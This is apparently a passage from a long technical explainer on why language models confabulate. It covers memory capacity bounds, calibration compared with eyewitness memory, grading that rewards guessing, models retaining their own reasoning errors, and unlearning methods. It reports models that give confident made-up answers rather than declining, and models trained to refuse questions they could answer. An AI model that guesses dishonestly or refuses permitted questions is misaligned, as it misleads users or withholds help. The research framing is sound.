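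In a second experiment, they used LoRA to adapt Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion weights. This method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs looked genuine because they had real prefixes and valid check digits. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but it still needed 14 to 22 percent more memory than the minimum, and the ISBNs took no less memory to store than the random numbers. In one ISBN run, the add-on had 208,896 weights, about 21 per book, but stored only 3.4 bits per book. A model that recognizes every real ISBN can reject at most 91 percent of false ones with that much memory.

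These experiments show that real networks come fairly close to the theoretical limit. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the networks only scored claims and didn't write answers. Some of the ISBNs counted as false may belong to real books outside the sample of 10,000.

Guo and Li also cite an experiment in which Zhixuan Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 400,000 fictional biographies and had them write profiles. For people who appeared only four times in the training text, the largest model, with 253 million weights, got about 40 percent of the details right. A model with 7 million weights still wrote grammatical profiles, but it invented details and got nearly everything wrong.

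Even a large model may have little memory available for rare facts. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example could in theory store 3.4 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. But grammar and other widely useful patterns reduce the training loss much more than a rare fact does, so a model learns them first and rare facts share the remaining capacity. Common training techniques, such as the penalty on large weights, also discourage memorization. Guo and Li therefore expect only a small fraction of the total memory to be available for rare facts.

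### The recall and false-positive bound

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derived a limit for any model that accepts claims above some score and rejects the rest. Let *a* be the recall, meaning the share of true facts that the model accepts, and let *R* be the information it has per fact, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). When facts are a tiny share of all claims, the share of false claims that it accepts is at least

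exp(−(*R* + *h*(*a*)) / *a*),

where *h*(*a*) = −*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*) is the binary entropy of *a*. This entropy is 0 at full recall and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the recall is one half.

The bound follows from the KL divergence. If *β* is the share of false claims that the model accepts, the divergence between its decisions on facts and on false claims is

*a* ln(*a*/*β*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *β*)),

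and this can't be more than *R*. The parts that contain only *a* add up to −*h*(*a*). The part that contains 1 − *β* is never negative, so leaving it out gives *a* ln(1/*β*) − *h*(*a*) ≤ *R*, which rearranges into the bound.

Suppose a model has 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, of memory per fact. At full recall, the lower bound on the share of false claims it accepts is exp(−1.39), or 1/4. At half recall, the bound falls to exp(−(1.39 + 0.69)/0.5) = exp(−4.16), or 1/64. Forgetting half of the facts therefore lets the model reject false claims much more reliably.

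Part of this improvement depends on which facts the model forgets. If a developer chose in advance which half to keep, each of those facts would get 4 bits and the minimum error rate would be 1/16. The minimum falls to 1/64 only if the model can keep whichever facts fit its memory best. A developer who cares which facts the model keeps, as a hospital would, has to accept a higher error rate or use more memory.

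### What a birthday costs

At a false-positive rate of 1/4, the model accepts a person's true birthday along with about 91 false ones. At half recall and a rate of 1/64, it accepts an average of between five and six false dates per person, and the true one only half the time. Reducing the average to one false date with full recall takes log₂ 364, or about 8.5, bits per person. Storing the date itself also takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) and leaves no false dates, since each person has only one birthday.

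Someone trying to extract the birthday needs the same 8.5 bits. A model that stores 2 bits per person narrows 365 dates down to about 92 candidates, which protects the person fairly well but makes the model useless as a source. Each further bit halves the number of candidates for the honest user and the extractor alike. If both can question the model in the same way, no method of storing the birthday in the weights can give the honest user a reliable answer and deny it to the extractor.

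Differential privacy makes this conflict explicit. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, a model that would otherwise guess a birthday at random has at most about a 2 percent chance of getting it right if the date appears in only one training sequence.

### Facts that a model saw but stored badly

A model can also be wrong because it never saw the fact. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combined both sources of error in one formula. Suppose there are *N* questions, each with *k* equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to *M* of them in training, stores what it learned in *B* bits, and then has to answer all the questions. Its overall error rate is at least

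(*M*/*N*) · *δ*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*k*).

The second term covers the questions that the model never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers those it did see. Here *δ*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate with *r* bits per fact, which is the value of *D* that solves

log₂ *k* − *h*₂(*D*) − *D* log₂(*k* − 1) = *r*,

where *h*₂ is the binary entropy in bits. If *r* is at least log₂ *k*, the error rate is zero.

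With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts. The table gives the minimum error rates when there are 5,000 questions and the model divides this memory evenly among all the facts it sees.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on facts seen | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
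| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

A model that stored 48 of 5,000 facts perfectly and guessed the rest would get 89.1 percent of answers wrong. It could lower this to 83.1 percent by spreading its memory thinly over all 5,000, but then users could not rely on it for any fact. Training that rewards overall accuracy and gives no credit for "I don't know" therefore favors a model that remembers every fact unreliably.

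A model could instead store 48 facts and decline the other 4,952 questions. The formula underestimates the memory this would take, because it leaves out the record of which questions the model has seen. Wang and colleagues give the size of that record as log₂ of the number of ways to choose *M* questions out of *N*, which is about 390 bits for 48 out of 5,000. This is more than twice the memory needed for the facts themselves. A model could save some of this memory with a filter that sometimes misclassifies an unfamiliar question as familiar, but each such error could lead to a confabulation.

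### Teaching models thousands of random digits

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models fail on facts they were trained on. They invented names, assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained LoRA add-ons of different sizes on these pairs. An add-on's size depends on its rank. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, gave the wrong digit for a name it was trained on. Random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

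| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Three other models showed the same pattern. Rewording the questions increased errors. A DeepSeek model that had learned 2,048 facts was wrong 5.2 percent of the time on the original wording and 19.6 percent on a paraphrase. Shared structure reduced errors. The error rate on 28,672 questions fell from 86.6 to 56.3 percent when they depended on only 2,868 independent facts.

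The experiment shows that a model can see a fact many times and still get it wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the add-ons ran out of room. The 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits, and even the rank-4 add-on has about 3 million weights. It could store about 500,000 bits at the 0.17 bits per weight that Guo and Li measured for their larger add-on. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so the models probably failed because they had learned the facts too weakly and because the facts interfered with each other. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating rank as a measure of memory in bits. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a developer could fix weak learning with more training, whereas a shortage of memory would require a larger model or fewer facts.

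### Where the assumptions fail

All three theories assume that facts are random. Many real facts are partly predictable, so a model needs fewer bits to store them. A person's native language, for example, can often be guessed from where they grew up. The bounds apply best to details that are hard to predict, such as birthdays, phone numbers and case citations, and models often get these wrong.

The membership results assume that true claims are rare. If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether someone is left-handed, one bit is enough to store the answer, and the system doesn't have to accept any false claims. Guo and Li found the same pattern of errors when 30 percent of all strings were facts, but in that case the networks used 40 to 45 percent more memory than the theoretical minimum, so the theory described them less accurately.

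The closed-world assumption, that the model has seen every fact and all other claims are false, makes the problem easier than it really is, because a claim the model has never seen may well be true. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) proved that, without this assumption, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data will invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in that data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, at least about 20 percent of the birthdays that such a model produces will be invented. More memory wouldn't fix this, because the missing facts aren't in the data.

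A model can beat that limit if its probabilities don't match the data. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with a very simple text generator and 25,000 possible statements about who ate what and where, 2,000 of which they counted as true. The generator produced modestly fewer false statements when they made it overconfident about some of the facts in its training data, and more when they added privacy noise.

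The bounds limit only what a model's weights can hold, so they don't apply to facts the model can look up in an external database. They also don't show that a given model's false statements come from a lack of memory.

### Memory of facts and memory of the training data

Some of what a model remembers is of no use for answering questions. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model's weights hold about its training data into three parts:

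*I*(*W*; *S*) = *I*(*W*; *Θ*) + *I*(*W*; *B* | *Θ*) + *I*(*W*; *K* | *Z*).

Here *W* stands for the weights, *S* for the training data, and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first part is what the weights reveal about general rules, *Θ*. The second is what they reveal about atomic facts, *B*, beyond what the rules imply. The third is what they reveal about which facts happened to be in the training data, *K*, to someone who already knows all the true facts, *Z*. Xu and colleagues call this third part excess memorization.

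Suppose Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. These atomic facts, together with a rule about families, imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned both facts and the rule can name Alice's grandmother even if the training text never did. If it answers equally well and equally confidently whether or not the training data included the sentence "Carol is Alice's grandmother", nobody can tell from its behavior whether the sentence was there, and the model has no excess memorization of it. The record of which true statements were in the training data adds no information about what is true, so a developer could in principle remove it without making the model less accurate.

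The fact that Bob's mother is Carol is different, because no rule implies it. If total memory is at most *C* nats and the model accepts all *n* atomic facts, then

*C*(rules) + *C*(excess) + *n* · ln(1/*β*) ≤ *C*,

where *β* is again the share of false claims that it accepts and the first two terms are the least memory that the rules and the excess memorization take up. For a million facts, getting *β* down to 1/4 takes 2 million bits, and getting it down to one in a thousand takes about 10 million. A developer who removes atomic facts from memory therefore has to accept lower recall or more false claims. Removing excess memorization has the opposite effect, since it frees memory for the facts.

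Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small networks, with up to 18.4 million weights, that learned family-style relations. Each network learned 24,704 atomic facts and some of the facts that followed from them. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false claims that got through. Among networks of the same size trained on the same number of facts, those that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than those that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger networks could reach zero false claims because this small world had a finite number of plausible claims. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the three kinds of information directly, so the experiment supports the theory only in outline.

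Atomic facts often can't be separated from excess memorization when the information is private. If hundreds of pages give an actor's birthday, a model can learn the date without revealing whether any particular page was in its training data. But suppose only one hospital note records Anna Berg's diagnosis, and the diagnosis can't be inferred from a general rule. A model that reliably states it reveals that it trained on the note. A developer therefore can't remove the evidence that the note was in the data without also removing the diagnosis.

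## Whether a model can tell remembering from guessing

People can rely on a system with gaps in its memory if it identifies those gaps. The capacity bounds showed that tracking them also takes memory, so a model with limited memory can't do it perfectly. How close it comes depends on how well it can assess its own knowledge and on whether training rewards it for answering "I don't know."

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson told a jury that Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her. She was sincere and certain but wrong, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, point out that she had been much less sure at first. When the police showed her a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence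 grew after the police confirmed her choice.

Self-knowledge means keeping track of what one knows and doesn't know, and Thompson's hesitation suggests she had some at the start. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70 percent of the claims a well-calibrated person makes with 70 percent confidence are true. Source memory is knowing where one learned something. By the time of the trial, some of Thompson's certainty came from the police, but she apparently mistook it for memory of the crime.

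Good calibration doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. Someone who gets 60 percent of quiz answers right and states 60 percent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but a listener can't tell which answers to trust.

### How people judge their own memories

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of source memory, in which people infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, because it has no label recording where it came from. A memory full of sights and sounds seems to come from a real event, and one that mostly contains the effort of thinking seems imagined. This usually works, but an encyclopedia entry with the same title describes everyday failures, such as not knowing whether one took a pill or only thought about it, or telling a joke to the person one heard it from.

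To measure source memory, psychologists might have people hear words in a man's or a woman's voice, then ask which words they recognize and who said each one. The usual score, as defined in HED, a standard for describing experiments, is the share of recognized words that people assign to the right source. Someone who recognizes 80 words and gets the voice right for 60 of them scores 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In Johnson, Kounios and Reeder's *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, people could identify the source of imagined items sooner than the source of perceived ones. This fits the idea that people use different kinds of evidence to work out the source.

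People also have a feeling of knowing, a sense that they know an answer they can't bring to mind. The psychologist Joseph Hart tested this in 1965 by asking people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they would recognize the answer, then gave them a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were better than chance. Asher Koriat later argued that the feeling depends on how much partial information a person recalls, whether or not it is right. On his account, someone who recalls several wrong details may feel as sure as someone who recalls the right ones.

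### When a witness's confidence is informative

By 2016, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70 percent of them. Many courts concluded that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and some told juries to disregard it. Wixted and Wells argue that this conclusion is wrong. In the exoneration cases that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, every mistaken witness was confident at trial, but most had been unsure when they first picked the suspect.

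Wixted and Wells find that confidence is a good guide when the police test a witness's memory early and properly. The line-up should contain one suspect and at least five similar-looking people whom the police know to be innocent. The officer should give no hints, and the witness should say immediately how sure they are. In staged crimes and police field studies that met such conditions, adults who confidently identified the suspect were usually right. Low confidence at that point is a warning that the identification may be wrong, whatever the conditions. In published replies, Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund argued that confidence can be informative even when the police fall short of these standards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

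Human memory therefore carries usable information about its own reliability, but feedback can destroy that information. The same may be true of language models. A model's closest equivalent to a witness's first statement is the probability it assigns to an answer before developers train it on feedback.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models at this early stage. The models, from Anthropic, had between 800 million and 52 billion weights. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the models' predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and computed

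calibration error = average over the groups of |average confidence − share correct|.

The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the options were lettered and the models answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. This suggests that models may also have trouble abstaining, which likewise requires them to reject every answer they consider.

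Most users ask open questions, so Kadavath and colleagues also had the models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates tended to be too high, but they were still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question, perhaps because disagreement among the attempts was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

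In the most direct test of self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a question alone, how often they would answer it correctly. If a model got a question right in seven attempts out of ten, the correct prediction was 0.7. After training on trivia, the models could also partly tell which arithmetic and programming problems they would solve, but their confidence on these was poorly calibrated.

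A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers had two models of similar ability but different training data each predict its own success and the other's. Each predicted its own success somewhat better. The difference was small, so much of the apparent self-knowledge may have been knowledge of which questions are hard in general.

Further training often makes calibration worse. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring answers, and less well calibrated afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on human ratings, but could largely repair it by rescaling all of a model's probabilities with a single number. This training had therefore inflated the models' confidence without erasing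 the information behind it, whereas no such correction could have recovered Thompson's original doubt.

### Familiar names

Researchers at Anthropic have since found part of the mechanism inside models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions about people and declines others. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model to say that it can't answer. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress that default. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

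Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found similar signals in Google's small Gemma models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked about films, cities, sports players and songs, and looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the names a model could recall facts about from those it couldn't. Strengthening one pattern made the model refuse questions about familiar names, and strengthening another made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The patterns existed before the model was trained as a chatbot, and it seems to have learned during that training to use them for refusals.

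These experiments are strong evidence that models represent something about their own knowledge, because changing the signal changes the behavior. But the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact about it. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The signal also doesn't depend on the stored fact being true. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model confidently gave Dubai as the location of the Eiffel Tower when the question was in Arabic, and steering worked on that wrong answer too.

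Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing has the same weakness, since partial information can raise confidence whether it is right or wrong. A model that kept the gist of many subjects but lost the details would recognize many names but could no longer answer precise questions about them, so this mechanism would let through more false answers. Such a model would need a signal for whether it still has the particular fact.

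### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a model that can tell when it doesn't know may answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A student who is only 10 percent sure expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from leaving the question blank, so any guess that might be right improves the expected score. Developers choose between models and adjust training partly based on scores on standard benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't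 know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

The revised version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows show what each model would score per 100 questions if it lost points for every wrong answer.

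| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong answers | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent, so o4-mini didn't know more. GPT-5-mini's ordinary accuracy score was lower because it declined to answer some questions.

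This shows that the usual grading favors models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that grading. Kalai and colleagues accept that models make things up before anyone grades them, but argue that grading keeps later training from correcting this. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that a few special tests for honesty won't help much while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

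### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract points for errors and to say so in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.6 points on average. An answer with an 80 percent chance gains 0.2.

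Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state how confident a model should be before it answers. A model can't adjust to a threshold it isn't given, and the right threshold depends on the use. An error about an elevator's weight limit, for example, does more harm than one about what an acronym stands for.

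A February 2026 experiment tested how this would change the incentive to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave no final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. The table compares scores with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score when an error costs 1 point, no check | Score when an error costs 1 point, with check |
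|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The accuracy columns come from questions that didn't mention scoring. On those questions, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28 percent to 9 percent, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score.

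The models were worse at following the threshold. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question. A model can thus respond to a threshold without applying it correctly, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws for open models. Penalties change what a model gains from guessing, but it still has to estimate *p*. If its memory gives a fact and a falsehood the same score, no threshold can separate them. Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely state a threshold, so in ordinary use a model has to judge for itself how much an error matters.

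Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly. Researchers at MIT describe it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when *q* equals the true chance of being right. For a guess that has a 60 percent chance, stating 60 percent earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.2. In the researchers' tests, this improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding only right answers often made calibration worse. But the model still earns something for every guess, so the user has to notice the low number and act on it.

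### Training models to decline

More knowledge hasn't removed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57 percent of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which was the highest score at the time. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of declining, according to the blog Live in the Future. Overall, it answered somewhat under 40 percent of the questions wrongly and declined about 5 percent.

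Training can reduce such errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and decline when it didn't. This training made up only about 3 percent of its reinforcement learning. As training went on, confident errors became rarer on questions set aside for testing, while accuracy on the questions it knew stayed about the same. The model had therefore learned to decline selectively, since a general reluctance to answer would have lowered accuracy on those questions. The report lists right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a single score can hide a model that avoids errors by declining too many questions.

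Other training has had mixed effects. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models trained on human ratings often refuse questions they could answer and confidently answer ones they can't. Size alone doesn't predict how well a model abstains. Some models with 7 billion weights have done better after special training than ordinary ones with 70 billion.

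A model that stores fewer facts may even be better at detecting when it lacks an answer. Cohen and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained with placeholders instead of names. They trained each model on one set of questions, tested it on a second set, and then trained it further with its wrong answers from the second set replaced by "I don't know the answer". The placeholder models averaged 29.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 23.2 for ordinary models. This gives some support to the idea that a forgetful model can be more trustworthy, but both scores are low and the models were small.

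### When a model learns its own mistakes

Reinforcement learning can also put false facts into a model's memory. Models now usually write out their reasoning before answering, and in training the reward often depends only on the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward makes the whole text more probable, including the claim about Arizona.

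Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether the false parts stick. They trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 3,609 trivia questions and separately on as many questions about a collection of stories and articles. From reasoning that had led to a right answer, they extracted a false statement *h* and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They then asked that question at several points in training and computed

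*m*(*h*) = (average rate of choosing *h* after the reward) − (rate of choosing *h* just before it).

The average increase was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded false statements that the models had made about questions outside the training set. General changes in the models therefore don't explain why rewarded falsehoods became more attractive. The models retained statements they had taken back in their reasoning almost exactly as well as the others, and the effect lasted through a second round of training.

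After the reward, the models were also 7.23 points less likely to reject these statements by picking "none of the above" when it was the right choice. One Qwen model's rate fell from 41.6 to 24.0 percent on the questions about stories and articles.

The effect was strongest on the questions a model found hardest. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and weights each attempt by how much its score differs from the others. In the standard version, if one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6. If seven are right, each gets about 0.4. A rare success therefore reinforces everything in its reasoning much more strongly than a common one. A model with poor factual memory would find more questions hard, so this kind of training would probably do it more harm.

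An increase of five points is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal did find that the models also became more likely to generate the false statements when answering the original questions. A language model picked out and judged the false statements, so some labels may be wrong. But between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements, so even a small effect per statement could add up.

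Something similar happened to Thompson, whose hesitant guess turned into certainty after the police approved it. Bartlett also noticed that frequent retelling fixes the form of a story, errors included. But the police approved Thompson's false belief itself, whereas the models earned their reward for a right answer that happened to come with a false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal measured which option the models chose, so their results don't show that the models became certain. Developers can also save a copy of a model before training and question it later, while nobody could go back to Thompson's memory as it was before the police spoke to her.

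Penalizing wrong final answers wouldn't solve this problem, because the final answers here were right. Developers could check every sentence of the reasoning, but that takes a lot of work for long texts. Penalizing every false statement might also make a model less likely to try out ideas and correct them, a habit that helps it with mathematics and programming.

### Where a claim came from

Models are much worse at source memory than at calibration. The weights keep no record of where a fact came from, so a model has to reconstruct the source as it would any other partly remembered detail. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave plausible but wrong titles, and none gave the right year. Rarity doesn't fully explain such errors, since publications often appear on several web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest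 that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing references.

Kadavath and colleagues noted the more basic problem that a model in their experiments had no way to distinguish text it had written from text someone else had supplied. People sometimes confuse the two, as when they retell a joke to its author, but they usually have some evidence of which is which.

External tools can partly make up for a model's inability to tell remembering from guessing. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches trillions of training tokens for long passages that match parts of an answer word for word, and shows the documents within seconds. A reader can then see whether a claim appeared in the training data and judge its source.

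A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document, because the same words may appear in many others. The tool also misses claims that the model has paraphrased, and a model with human-like memory would paraphrase nearly everything. For such a model, a tool would have to search by meaning, which makes false matches more likely. It still couldn't trace a false claim that the model picked up from its own reasoning during training, unless the developers had saved that reasoning and made it searchable.

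## Removing knowledge after training

Goldfish loss and privacy noise can only protect text that a model hasn't trained on yet. If Anna Berg finds out that a finished model can name her disease, its developers could delete the hospital note and train a new model from scratch, but that can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Developers want it for private and copyrighted text, and for dangerous knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon.

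In most tests so far, unlearning has trained models not to state facts that remain in their weights. Some methods also cause models to replace the missing answers with made-up ones.

### Four reasons for not answering

Suppose four chatbots all reply "I don't know" when someone asks what disease Anna Berg has. The first was never trained on the hospital note that records her diagnosis. The second was, but its developers later erased the diagnosis from its weights. The third still has the diagnosis in its weights, but ordinary questions no longer bring it out. The fourth could name the disease but has been trained to refuse.

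| State | What a user sees | What a regulator finds | What an attacker gets | Is "I don't know" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | "I don't know", or a guess | No note in the training records | A guess | Yes |
| Erased | "I don't know", or a guess | The note in the records, but no test that recovers the diagnosis | A guess | Yes |
| Hidden but recoverable | "I don't know", or a guess | The note in the records, and the diagnosis after a thorough test | The diagnosis, with some effort | No |
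| Known but refused | A refusal, in whatever words the developers chose | The note in the records, and the diagnosis after a simple test | The diagnosis, often with less effort | No |

A regulator needs the training records and the weights to find all this out, because chatting with the model shows only what the user sees. Even with full access, it is hard to tell whether the diagnosis has been erased or just hidden very well, because a failed attempt to recover it may only mean that nobody has tried the right method.

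A model that refuses can still be honest if it replies that it doesn't share people's medical details. But if it refuses only for Berg and replies "I don't know" for her neighbors, an insurer can infer that there is something to find, so it has to refuse for everyone. A model in any of the four states might also invent a disease, which misleads the user whatever the weights contain.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave erasure an exact definition. Let *θ* be the weights after training, *U* the unlearning procedure, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could guess. The procedure has erased the answer if

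*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training text had said so. After erasure, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. If someone could tell 75 percent of the time, the weights would still contain at least 0.19 of the one bit that it takes to record the answer.

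Even a model that nobody has tried to change can contain facts that its answers don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested how well possible answers could be ranked using three language models' outputs and using their internal activity. The internal activity revealed more knowledge in every case, by 40 percent on average. A model that fails to answer a question may therefore still contain the answer, whether or not it has undergone unlearning.

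### Three families of method

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further on two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains a sample of what it should keep. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the combined loss as

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λ* · *L*(retain),

where *λ* sets how much weight the retain set gets. The retain part is usually the ordinary training loss. The methods differ in the forget part, and fall into three families.

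Refusal training uses ordinary training on new answers. Developers pair each question about the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know", and minimize

−log *p*("I don't know" | question).

This makes the refusal more probable. The loss doesn't mention the fact itself, so the weights that store it may hardly change.

Other methods scramble the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The best-known method of this kind, RMU, picks a random direction *u* and a scale *c*, and trains the model to minimize the average of

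‖*a*ₜ − *c* · *u*‖²

over the tokens *t* of the forget set, where *a*ₜ is the token's activation at a chosen layer. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question was. A related method trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens.

The third family pushes down the likelihood of the forgotten text. Gradient ascent does this by running training backwards. It takes the ordinary update rule and flips the sign,

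*w* ← *w* + *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

so that each step makes the text less probable. The loss −log *p* has no upper limit, so the pushing never stops by itself, and it can ruin the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this problem by minimizing

(2/*β*) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*),

where *p* is the probability of the text now, *p*₀ its probability before unlearning, and *β* a setting. With *β* at 1, the push on log *p* falls to 18 percent of its starting strength once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 2 percent once it is a hundredth as probable. Gradient ascent would still be pushing at full strength.

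None of these losses measures how much information is left in the weights. They only change how the model responds to the text it is meant to forget, so checking whether the facts are gone takes a separate test.

### Getting the facts back

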